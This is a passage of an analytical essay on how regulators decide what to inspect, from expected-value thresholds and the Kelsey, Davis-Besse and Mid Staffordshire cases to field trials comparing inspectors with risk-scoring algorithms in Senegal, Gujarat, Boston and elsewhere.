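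Suppose a leak would do $2 million of damage, and a timely inspection would prevent it. If the inspection costs $5,000, it is worth making if the probability of a leak is above 0.25%. Shutting the plant down instead, at a cost of $400,000, is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. An inspector who puts the chance of a leak at 3% therefore has ample reason to inspect the plant but far too little to close it. A hunch can justify an inspection even when it is much too weak to justify a penalty, which also requires proof of a breach, even if the expected benefits exceed the costs.

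The 0.25% threshold is a little low because it assumes that the inspection would find any such leak. If it would find only half of them, it prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 0.5%. If inspectors are fully booked, inspecting on a hunch must also be worth more than the visit it displaces, which may have had a 1% chance of finding an equally dangerous leak.

This formula needs the best estimate of p, but the rule of three gives an upper limit. After 300 clean inspections that limit is 1%, which is close to the highest rate that the data allow. It is also four times the 0.25% threshold, so using it in the formula would suggest that the agency should keep inspecting. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper limits like this one can backfire in later decisions.

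But when there are no violations on record, the best estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. An analyst who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gets an estimate of 1/302, or 0.33%, and should recommend the inspection. One who starts from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, gets 0.17% and should not recommend it. Statisticians regard both starting points as neutral, so the paper recommends using all the available knowledge to set the starting point. An inspector who knows how this kind of valve fails, or what happened at a similar plant abroad, can supply some of that knowledge.

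One objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any inspection, because an inspector can always say that a hazard nobody has ever seen has merely escaped the records. Part of the answer is that the limits for separate hazards should not simply be added together. If an agency lists 50 imaginable hazards and allows 1% for each because 300 inspections found none of them, adding the limits suggests that up to half of all firms could be dangerous. But if inspectors would have noticed all 50, the limit for the whole list is also about 1%, because the same 300 inspections found no hazard of any kind. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related criticism of the rule of three, that its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities.

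A gap in the data removes a reason for reassurance, but it does not show that a particular hazard is present. The same records may fail to rule out many other hazards, so an inspector who wants to prioritise one needs positive evidence for it, such as a physical mechanism that could cause it, problems at similar firms or something seen on site.

### When the company has to prove safety

In the autumn of 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed the application. The drug was already available in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's account of her career. Kelsey was assessing a product rather than inspecting a firm, but like an inspector, she had to decide whether a lack of reported harm meant that there was none.

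Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought that Merrell's application could not show that thalidomide was safe. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it contained too few physicians' reports, and those relied largely on testimonials. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, singled out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose and wrote that this was true of no other substance. Satisfied doctors would probably have written much the same testimonials whether or not the drug harmed patients slowly or harmed someone other than the patient.

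In February 1961 Kelsey saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. The letter was positive evidence of harm, and she kept asking for more safety data, particularly on fetuses, according to Upworthy Science. The manufacturer withdrew the drug overseas that November, and Merrell withdrew its application early in 1962.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains that when Kelsey first asked for better evidence on thalidomide, she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe, only that Merrell had not proved it safe. At that point she had not guessed that it caused birth defects, though people often tell the story as one about a brilliant hunch. The case therefore supports trusting experts to recognise inadequate data more than it supports trusting their intuitions about what the data would show.

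The law also made it easy for her to act on her doubts. Manufacturers had to provide evidence of safety before they could sell a drug, so Kelsey only had to tell Merrell that its evidence was inadequate, without having to prove harm.

 

Merrell's representative resented the delay, but Kelsey held that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs". Delay would have harmed patients far more if the drug had been the only treatment for a fatal disease. Inspectors usually start from a weaker position than Kelsey did, because the restaurant is already open and the agency has to show a breach before closing it.

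### When looking means shutting down

The decision rule is harder to apply when an inspection burdens a company as much as a sanction would. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this problem in 2001 at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. Another plant had found cracks in its nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

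The NRC had no direct evidence of a leak, but it had good reasons to suspect one. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists them. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Three had cracks running around the nozzle, which can break it off. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leaks were likely. Yet the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds, and it could not get that proof without a shutdown.

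NRC staff drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be hazardous, but the agency then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. It relied partly on a risk estimate. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would break off and cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370:

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 a year

For the seven extra weeks, it arrived at about 1 in 200,000, although simply scaling down the yearly figure gives nearer 1 in 140,000.

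GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion from the boric acid in the cooling water. The NRC had also made no estimate of its uncertainty, which can matter more than the central figure. Suppose it had allowed a 10% chance that the model omitted something important, in which case the true risk was 100 times higher. The average risk would then have been

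0.9 × 1/200,000 + 0.1 × 100/200,000 ≈ 1/18,000

or about 11 times the NRC's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the model was wrong.

According to GAO, even the original estimate exceeded the level at which the NRC, under its own guidance, would normally refuse a licence change. The NRC (2004) objected to this account of its risk estimates. Its officials told GAO that the extra risk was temporary and that the agency had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

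In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. Acid had eaten through to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage over the preceding year at 6 in 1,000. That figure also includes faults in the emergency pumps and in the sump that supplies them, so it cannot be compared with the 2001 estimate. For the damaged lid alone, the analysis put the chance above 1 in 10,000, which is itself nearly twice the yearly figure from 2001.

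Davis-Besse is a good argument against trusting a risk estimate too far, but it does not clearly support relying on expert judgement instead. Some NRC staff were worried about letting the reactor run on, and one official wanted a shutdown because there were too few data to show that the risk was low. None of them told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. The inspectors based at the plant knew that there was boric acid on the reactor's lid and that it had clogged air monitors. The resident inspector had also been in a position to see rust on the lid in 2000, when the reactor was already shut down for refuelling and a closer look would have cost little. The inspectors did not know what these signs meant, and their experience had not given them the feedback needed to develop reliable intuition.

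The routine measurements did not help them. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused most of the damage released about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for unexplained leaks. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led it to inspect less and ask fewer questions, much as a low risk score would. Other countries had acted earlier on the same general knowledge. France required extensive nozzle inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the lids it considered most vulnerable before anyone found cracks in them.

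### Acting without a significant result

The NRC's Inspector General accused the agency of demanding "absolute proof". The NRC denied this. A less strict standard is statistical significance. A result is significant if data at least as extreme would be improbable, usually less than 5% likely, if there were no real effect. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company could ignore reports of harm that did not meet this standard.

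Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc that allegedly brought in about 70% of its sales. Investors alleged that the company had forecast strong growth without disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Three medical professionals and researchers had reported more than ten such patients, and two of them had pointed Matrixx to earlier studies linking zinc to loss of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to investors unless they were numerous enough to be statistically significant. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and let the case proceed.

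The ruling concerned what investors must allege to bring a case, so it does not settle how much proof a regulator needs. But the Court based its reasoning partly on what regulators do. In 2009 the FDA sent Matrixx a warning letter that cited 130 reports of lost smell, the small number of such reports about other nasal cold remedies, and published evidence that zinc salts can damage the sense of smell, but no statistically significant data. FDA rules also required a warning on a drug's label once reasonable evidence linked the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug caused it. A warning costs little compared with a ban, so by the cost-and-loss rule it should need less evidence.

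The Court did not hold that a handful of reports is always enough. The FDA entered nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events into its system in 2009, and many people fall ill after taking a drug that did them no harm. Matrixx pointed out that colds themselves can damage the sense of smell. *The Mattrix* (2011), a commentary published the same week, criticised the Court for missing the difference between statistical significance and study design. The distinction is fair, because if colds were causing all the losses, more reports would not show that zinc was to blame, even if the number looked statistically significant. The FDA's comparison of Zicam with other cold remedies did address that problem.

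### A warning that people explained away

At Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, the statistics did show a problem, and people who knew the hospital dismissed it. The figure in question was the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which is

100 × (actual deaths) / (deaths expected for patients of that kind).

Digital Health's *Data blindness* reports that a 2007 hospital guide gave the trust a three-year mortality ratio of 125, meaning 25% more deaths than expected. Further alerts followed over the next few months.

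The trust blamed its high mortality ratio on coding, the way staff recorded patients' conditions. This could have been true, because if a hospital's records omit serious illnesses, its patients look healthier than they are and the expected number of deaths is too low. A hospital with 50 deaths and 40 expected has a ratio of 125, but if better records raised the expected number to 50, the ratio would be 100, meaning deaths were as expected. According to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013), a rival indicator did not flag the trust.

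Jarman (2013) recounts that the trust gave the coding explanation to Monitor, the regulator considering its application for foundation status, and that the trust had logged on and viewed its mortality alerts 847 times. The explanation amounted to a downward override, based on a claim to private information by an organisation with a strong interest in the answer. Unlike a broken leg, the claim was hard to confirm at a glance, but someone could have tested it by comparing a sample of patients' notes with the codes.

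The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated standards of care, sent investigators to Mid Staffs. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* reports that the Commission found some coding problems, but less than a 5% probability that the high death rates were due to chance. The investigators talked to patients and staff and found very poor emergency care. On some wards, staff had left patients unwashed, unfed and without their medicines.

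The case does not show that mortality ratios are reliable. A ratio of 125 was a good reason to visit the wards, but it was weak evidence of what had happened there. In *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry*, Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013) objected to using the ratios as a screening test, in which hospitals that fail face scrutiny and those that pass do not. This is the selective labels problem again, because nobody learns how many hospitals with normal ratios were neglecting their patients. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* points out that in 2009 the same company's guide listed Mid Staffordshire among the most improved hospitals, at about the time that the regulator was calling it "appalling". The often-repeated figure of 400 to 1,200 excess deaths is also doubtful. According to HSJ, it appeared in a draft of the Commission's report, and the chairman removed it before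 publication.

### The hunches nobody remembers

All these cases are famous because something went wrong, or nearly did, so they are a poor sample of regulators' decisions. Richard Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, complained about this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, after the Inspector General criticised the Davis-Besse delay. He argued that the staff had judged the nozzle cracks correctly, since the cracks found in 2002 were within the range they had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, and Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them by what was discovered later.

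That is a reasonable standard, but it does not fully excuse the NRC, because some of the relevant knowledge was already in its files. GAO cites a 1994 internal memo in which the NRC recognised that a leaking crack could corrode the lid. The agency had set the danger aside because some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. When FirstEnergy investigated, it concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The fair criticism, which does not depend on knowing about the cavity, is that the NRC did not revisit its old assumption as that time ran out.

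Hindsight distorts the record of hunches even more. Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide became famous, but few people remember a reviewer who held up a drug that turned out to be safe. Inspectors' memories are likely to be selective in the same way. Suppose inspectors follow up 1,000 hunches and 30, or 3%, turn out to be right. If they remember all 30 successes but only 10 of the 970 failures, they will believe their hunches are right three times out of four. Meehl's remedy of recording every hunch before the visit and counting the failures applies here too.

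Hunches could still justify inspections even if their true success rate were only 3%. With the earlier figures, 1,000 inspections would cost $5 million and avert $60 million in losses. That is an excellent return unless the inspectors could have made more useful visits in the same time. Shutting down 1,000 plants on the same hunches would cost $400 million and avert the same $60 million. Inspectors who believed that they were right 75% of the time would think those shutdowns justified.

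## Who chooses better which firms to inspect?

Tracking inspectors' hunches would show how often they are right, but an agency choosing between its inspectors and an algorithm also needs to know which would find more violations with the same number of visits. The most direct way to find out is to let each choose half of the firms to inspect. Senegal's tax authority began doing this in 2018, and its inspectors did better than the algorithm.

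### Senegal's divided audit programme

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) study a country where tax inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is a common reason for taking such choices away from officials.

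According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr 2018), inspectors first proposed firms without knowing which ones the algorithm would choose. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took the same number from the top. Some firms got a full audit, done by a team at the firm's premises, and others a short audit, done by one inspector from the office. In 2018 the two methods together selected 317 firms for full audits, but only 16 were on both lists.

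*How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early draft of the study, describes how the researchers built the score. The final version of the score had ten indicators. Four were discrepancies between a firm's tax return and records kept by others, such as reported sales lower than customs data implied. Six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. Larger irregularities earned more points. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave discrepancies more weight, because a low margin may only mean that business is bad. They added up each firm's points over four years.

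The algorithm was a points system much like the one Burgess used for parole, because Senegal had too few digitised audit results to estimate weights. The inspectors could also draw on what they knew about particular firms and trades.

Inspectors also preferred bigger firms. In the 2022 draft, the firms they chose reported 50% to 80% more revenue than those the algorithm chose. In the Dakar offices studied in 2019, inspectors almost never chose a firm with a turnover below 16 million CFA francs (roughly €25,000), while the score treated low declared turnover as a warning sign. The score's approach makes sense for finding firms that hide their sales, but not for recovering as much money as possible. A shop with an 80% chance of owing 1 million francs owes 0.8 million on average, and a wholesaler with a 40% chance of owing 10 million owes 4 million on average, but a score based only on the chance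 would rank the shop first. Some of the inspectors' advantage may therefore come from pursuing a different aim rather than from knowing better who was cheating. Consistent with this, the 2022 draft found about the same evasion relative to turnover under both methods.

The estimates have changed a great deal between versions. The 2022 draft used partial data and found no significant difference in the amounts detected, and an abstract by Brockmeyer described the amounts as similar. In an earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) put the algorithm's shortfall at 89%. The revised abstract gives 47% without explaining the change. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who reviewed the paper's code for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This shows that the results follow from the data and the code, but not that the method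 is the best one. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the inspectors outperformed the algorithm than it is of the size of the difference.

A more sophisticated algorithm might not have changed the result. Bachas and colleagues simulated a machine-learning alternative and found that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2025, *README* to the replication files). It could learn only from audited firms, so it had the same selective-labels problem as any other model.

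Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The 2022 draft has direct evidence on the limits of the data. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in third-party records, such as those from customs or the treasury. For firms without such records, full audits chosen by the algorithm were about 11 percentage points less likely to end in a demand for payment than those chosen by inspectors. For firms with them, the algorithm's audits were about 10 points more likely to end in one. The algorithm seems to have worked well when it had third-party records to compare with the tax return.

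### Effort on cases the inspectors had not chosen

The same inspectors handled the cases chosen by the tax authority's staff and those chosen by the algorithm, so they could have made the algorithm look bad by putting less effort into its cases. They could tell the two kinds apart because their spreadsheets marked the algorithm's cases "New methods". The trial did not change their pay or career incentives. The head of the authority urged them to work through their cases in a set order that mixed the two kinds, but the researchers could not enforce it.

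In 2019, cases chosen by the authority's staff took 41 days on average, while those chosen by the algorithm took 19. The shorter time spent on the algorithm's cases may not reflect neglect, since larger firms take longer to audit and an inspector who finds nothing may finish early. Inspectors also left more of the algorithm's cases unopened, and firm size does not explain this, because they did so at almost every size of firm.

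The short audits allow a better test because the researchers chose some of those firms at random. The spreadsheets labelled both the random firms and the algorithm's choices "New methods", so inspectors could not tell them apart and opened cases on both at almost exactly the same rate. Among the opened cases, the random ones were 15 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own choices to end in a demand for payment, and the algorithm's were 8 percentage points less likely.

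The algorithm therefore seems to have done about 7 points better than chance, and a difference in effort can hardly explain that. The inspectors did 8 points better than the algorithm, which could reflect their knowledge, their effort or both. These figures all come from the 2022 draft and have wide margins of error.

Audits that nobody carried out could account for much of the shortfall in detected evasion. In the 2022 draft, inspectors started 57% of the full audits that the authority's staff had chosen. Suppose that they carried out 57% of their own and 40% of the algorithm's, a gap of 17 points, and that every completed audit found the same amount. The algorithm's half of the programme would still have detected 30% less, because 40/57 is about 0.70. If the 47% figure counts planned audits, including those that never took place, then each completed audit needs to have found only about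 a quarter less to explain the rest:

0.70 × 0.76 ≈ 0.53

When an inspector makes a downward override by not opening a case the algorithm recommended, nobody learns whether the decision was right, because the firm isn't inspected. The inspector may have skipped the firm out of resentment, or because everyone in the office knew that it had closed.

Inspectors also kept a good deal of discretion outside the programme. Almost three quarters of the short audits they started from 2018 to 2020 were of firms that had not been in the programme. An algorithm that fills half of an agency's plan may therefore choose far fewer than half of the inspections the agency carries out.

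### Discretion against chance in Gujarat

Officials also chose well in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to run an experiment on about 960 industrial plants. They doubled the rate of inspection for half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

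That result mixes the effect of making more visits with the effect of choosing them badly. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues modelled a regulator that has a rough signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment. By their estimates, half of the plants got less than one discretionary visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The discretionary visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

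The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, which was still better than none. Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The Gujarat study did not test an algorithm, so it cannot show whether a score would have chosen plants better than the officials did. It is good evidence against replacing officials' judgement with a lottery, but even a fairly crude score can beat chance. In the imaginary city, a formula using three facts also found three times as many violations as random visits. The study's threefold figure is an estimate from a model rather than a measured difference between two groups of plants.

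### Large gains in simulation

Most of the evidence in favour of algorithms comes from simulations, in which researchers use past records to calculate what a different choice of inspections would have found. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, did this for US facilities that discharge pollution into water. They predicted how likely each facility was to fail an inspection, then calculated that moving the inspections to the riskiest facilities would have found more than seven times as many violations as existing practice.

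They then added some of the limits that real agencies face. Every facility kept at least a small chance of a visit, since a firm that knows nobody will come has less reason to comply, and the plan accounted for differences between states' inspection budgets. Under these limits, inspections were predicted to find about twice as many violations as under existing practice. That would still be a large gain, but most of the original sevenfold gain depended on ignoring the limits.

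Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, had better data for a simulation because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, had chosen some of its inspections at random from workplaces with high injury rates. They compared inspected workplaces with similar ones that had not been randomly selected, and found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces.

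The random inspections let researchers estimate where a visit does the most good, which may not be where the risk is highest. Suppose one factory is expected to have 40 injuries and a visit would prevent one of them, while another is expected to have 20 and a visit would prevent four. An inspector following an ordinary risk score would visit the first factory and prevent three fewer injuries. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) applies the same idea to tax audits in Pakistan, estimating the money each audit would recover immediately, its effect on tax paid in later years, and its cost.

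OSHA's existing method was a simple rule based on injury records, so the workplace study compares a better formula with a cruder one. It does not show that a formula would choose better than an experienced inspector.

Predicted gains in tax and customs can be just as striking. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues calculated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits of Italian sole traders with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. If 100 audits now detect 100 units of evasion, the ten new ones would have to detect at least 38, an average of 3.8 each compared with 1 now. That is possible because evasion is very uneven, but the estimate relies on a model fitted to taxpayers whom officials had already decided to audit.

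The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes an algorithm for customs inspections in Paraguay that could raise the share of inspected shipments found to be fraudulent from 18% to 73%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. For every 100 inspections it makes now, customs would make about 30 and catch about 22 frauds instead of 18, an increase of only about a fifth. Most of the benefit would go to honest importers, whose goods would clear customs faster.

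### A hospital score that did not predict

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, used a statistical tool called Intelligent Monitoring to help decide which hospital trusts to inspect first. The tool combined many routine indicators into a risk score and sorted the trusts into six bands. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2017) compared the scores with the ratings that large inspection teams gave the same trusts after later visits.

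The scores did not predict the ratings. If the three riskiest bands count as high risk, the tool classified 47.6% of the trusts correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. It classed 43 poorly performing trusts as low risk and 11 well-performing trusts as high risk.

The tool did little better at finding the very worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts inadequate, and the riskiest band contained only 6 of them. The tool's accuracy on this test was 72.8%, whereas a tool that never called any trust inadequate would have been right about 87% of the time. The figures imply that the riskiest band held 27 of the 103 trusts, and 27 chosen at random would have included an average of 3.4 inadequate ones. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

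Inspectors visited trusts in every band, so this study largely avoids the problem of selective labels. But Griffiths and colleagues assume that the inspectors' ratings were right, and inspectors' findings vary for reasons unrelated to the place inspected. If the ratings were unreliable, even a good score would have matched them poorly. The researchers also did not ask inspectors to predict the ratings before the visits, so although the study shows that the tool was a bad guide, it does not show that inspectors would have been a better one.

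### Field trials with food

Algorithms have chosen better in some real inspections. Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learned epidemiology*, tested FINDER in Las Vegas in 2016 and in Chicago in 2016 and 2017. The system used anonymised Google data to estimate what share of a restaurant's visitors later searched for terms that suggested food poisoning. Each morning the health departments received a list of suspect restaurants and sent inspectors, who did not know which visits came from the list. The inspectors judged 52.3% of FINDER's 132 restaurants unsafe, compared with 24.7% of the 10,786 others they inspected.

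The paper's claim that FINDER's restaurants were 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe is based on a ratio of odds, adjusted for city and type of restaurant. The unadjusted share of unsafe restaurants was about 2.1 times as high in FINDER's group, which is still a large difference. The inspectors did not know who had chosen each restaurant, so they could not treat the algorithm's choices differently, whereas Senegal's inspectors could.

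FINDER was compared with weaker ways of choosing whom to inspect than those in Senegal, though. Most of the other visits were routine, made every 6 to 24 months whether or not anyone suspected a problem. In Chicago, FINDER also beat inspections prompted by complaints, 52.1% to 39.4%. Diners tend to blame the last place they ate, and FINDER traced 38% of the suspected illnesses to an earlier meal. Because FINDER had information that no inspector or customer could have known, the trial is better evidence for the value of a new source of data than for the claim that formulas use the same data better than people. The researchers also did not assign visits at random, and they tested only the restaurants with the strongest signals.

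*Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from more than 11 million food tests. On records from 2022, the model scored a randomly chosen high-risk case above a randomly chosen low-risk one about 91% of the time. In a trial in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in October 2024, officials planned 100 batches of samples by judgement alone and another 100 using the model's scores. The same team took all the samples and found violations in 9% of the batches planned by judgement alone and 11% of those planned with the scores.

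The difference is two batches. By the usual calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 6 percentage points worse to 10 better. A trial would need about 3,500 batches in each group to detect a real difference between 9% and 11%, by the same formula as for the plant valves. The Hangzhou result is encouraging, but it is not good evidence that the model helped.

The trial also shows how selective labels arise. The model rated fresh-food shops as very low risk, so officials using it sent no inspectors there, while the plan made without the model assigned those shops 23 batches.

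### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears once it is clear what each one compared.

| Setting | What the study compared | Real inspections or simulation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal, tax | Algorithm and inspectors | Real | Inspectors found more |
| Gujarat, pollution | Officials and chance | Real, plus a model | Officials did more good |
| US, water pollution | Algorithm and existing practice | Simulation | Algorithm found more |
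| US, workplace safety | Algorithm and a simpler rule | Simulation, using random inspections | Algorithm prevented more injuries |
| England, hospitals | Score and later ratings | Real | Score did not predict ratings |
| Las Vegas and Chicago, food | Algorithm, routine visits and complaints | Real | Algorithm found more |
| Hangzhou, food | Officials with and without scores | Real | No clear difference |

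Only the Senegal and Hangzhou studies compared inspections of firms chosen by an algorithm with inspections of firms chosen by officials. The Senegal result favours the inspectors, and the Hangzhou study was too small to favour either side. These results do not refute the many studies in which formulas predicted better than clinicians, because the inspectors in Senegal had information that the formula lacked. But they do mean that an agency should not assume formulas will have the same advantage in its own inspections.

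The quality of the data explains part of the pattern. FINDER succeeded with a rich new signal that arrived every day. Senegal's score did well where customs or treasury records could contradict a firm's tax return, and badly where the return was almost the only data available. The hospital tool had many indicators, but they cannot help much if none closely reflects what inspectors look for on the wards.

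Another experiment in Senegal shows that the task also matters. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared officials' and algorithms' valuations of properties in the capital for tax. Measured against valuations by real estate assessors, the algorithms' valuations were significantly more accurate, and they spread the tax more fairly. Both experiments were in Senegal, so a general shortage of administrative capacity cannot explain why algorithms did well in one and badly in the other.

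A likelier reason is that much of a building's value depends on features that anyone can record and the owner cannot easily hide, such as size and location, while firms evade tax largely by hiding things. Choosing which firms to audit also requires guessing whether an inspector could prove the evasion, which depends on the firm, the inspector and the time available.

An experiment in Peru suggests that officials may know a lot about their own colleagues. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied the country's environmental enforcement agency in the second half of 2023. An algorithm assigned cases to legal analysts, a job that managers normally did. It did not choose which firms to inspect, because the agency had already inspected them. When the algorithm assigned the cases, analysts were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case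 on time, down from about 40%. Fines and appeals did not change.

Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm broke that link because it had no data on who wrote well or coped with pressure. When the agency ran it, 34 of the 104 analysts had not yet been hired. The algorithm also suggested completion dates, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly when managers still assigned the cases. This evidence applies only indirectly to targeting, but a list of firms to audit also has to suit the people who will audit them, because a score can correctly identify a suspicious bank that nobody in the local office is able to investigate.

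Accurate targeting can also fail to increase enforcement. The International Growth Centre describes a machine-learning model in an Indian state that accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent tax deductions. Enforcement did not increase significantly. The model had learned from signs of fraud that were not always breaches the authority could act on, and the audit teams lacked the staff and procedures to follow up.

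Simulations leave out these obstacles because they treat every listed inspection as carried out, with the same care as before. Suppose a simulation gives the algorithm's list a hit rate of 50% and the inspectors' list 40%. If inspectors then carry out 57 of every 100 visits on their own list but only 40 on the algorithm's, as in the Senegal calculation, their own list yields about 23 violations and the algorithm's 20. The agency would find fewer violations with the algorithm's list, although the simulation predicted more.

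A simulation also assumes that firms still behave as they did in the old records. Bachas and colleagues cite research showing that when tax authorities gain a new source of information about firms, some firms move their evasion to items that are harder to check. A score that relies on customs data may therefore identify many evaders in its first year and fewer in its third. Inspectors face the same changes, but they may hear about a new trick from a colleague or a disgruntled bookkeeper before it appears in any database.

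Predicted gains will still influence many agencies' plans, because simulations are much quicker to run than trials. In a survey of Commonwealth tax authorities that the International Growth Centre helped to run, 80% had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. If an authority uses AI to select audits, a simulation can show that a score is worth trying. To find out whether the score chooses better than its current inspectors, the authority will need to audit both the firms the score selects and the firms the inspectors select.

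## Are inspectors right when they override?

An algorithm's list can do badly in a trial because it contains the wrong firms, or because inspectors do not visit the firms on it. Both may have happened in Senegal. A 2016 pilot in Boston separates these explanations more clearly. The algorithms there picked dirtier restaurants than the inspectors did, but the inspectors still mostly visited their own choices.

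*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) is the published study. Two earlier drafts contain more detail. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) names the city, and *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022 draft) gives the design and most of the figures.

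### Three lists of restaurants

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors. Each covered one part of the city for two years and then moved to another. The target was at least two visits a year to every restaurant, but inspectors reached only 40% of them, so it mattered where they went first.

Before each of the pilot's four two-week periods, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they intended to visit. The city's analysts then made two more rankings. One used the average number of violations at each restaurant's past inspections. The other used a random forest fitted to past inspections and to data from the review site Yelp, including ratings, prices and the text of reviews. The city took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each ranking, shuffled them into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it.

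The city told inspectors that it had used data to add some restaurants, but did not mention algorithms, in case the word put them off. Inspectors could still recognise the added restaurants, because they had written their own rankings.

A minor violation counted for one point, a critical one for two, and a direct risk of illness, such as poor refrigeration, for five. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20.

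| Who picked the restaurant | Number picked | Share visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The algorithms' picks had over 70% more points than the inspectors' picks. The gap is closer to 60% if inspectors also get credit for restaurants that one of the algorithms ranked highly. Glaeser and colleagues summarise it as over 50%. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own, and nearly all of them favoured their own.

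The random forest did no better than the simple average, which anyone could work out on paper. But the pilot was too small to show which was better, since the true gap could be about four points in either direction. The pilot is good evidence that both methods beat the inspectors' rankings, but only weak evidence that the Yelp data were useless.

Restaurants that both algorithms ranked highly were worse still, at about 15 points, and it made little difference whether the inspector had also ranked them highly.

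### The cost of skipping

Inspectors made 228 visits to the restaurants in the table and found 8.0 points on average. If they had visited all 205 of the algorithms' picks and used the remaining 23 visits for their own picks, the average would have been about 11.3 points, or 40% more.

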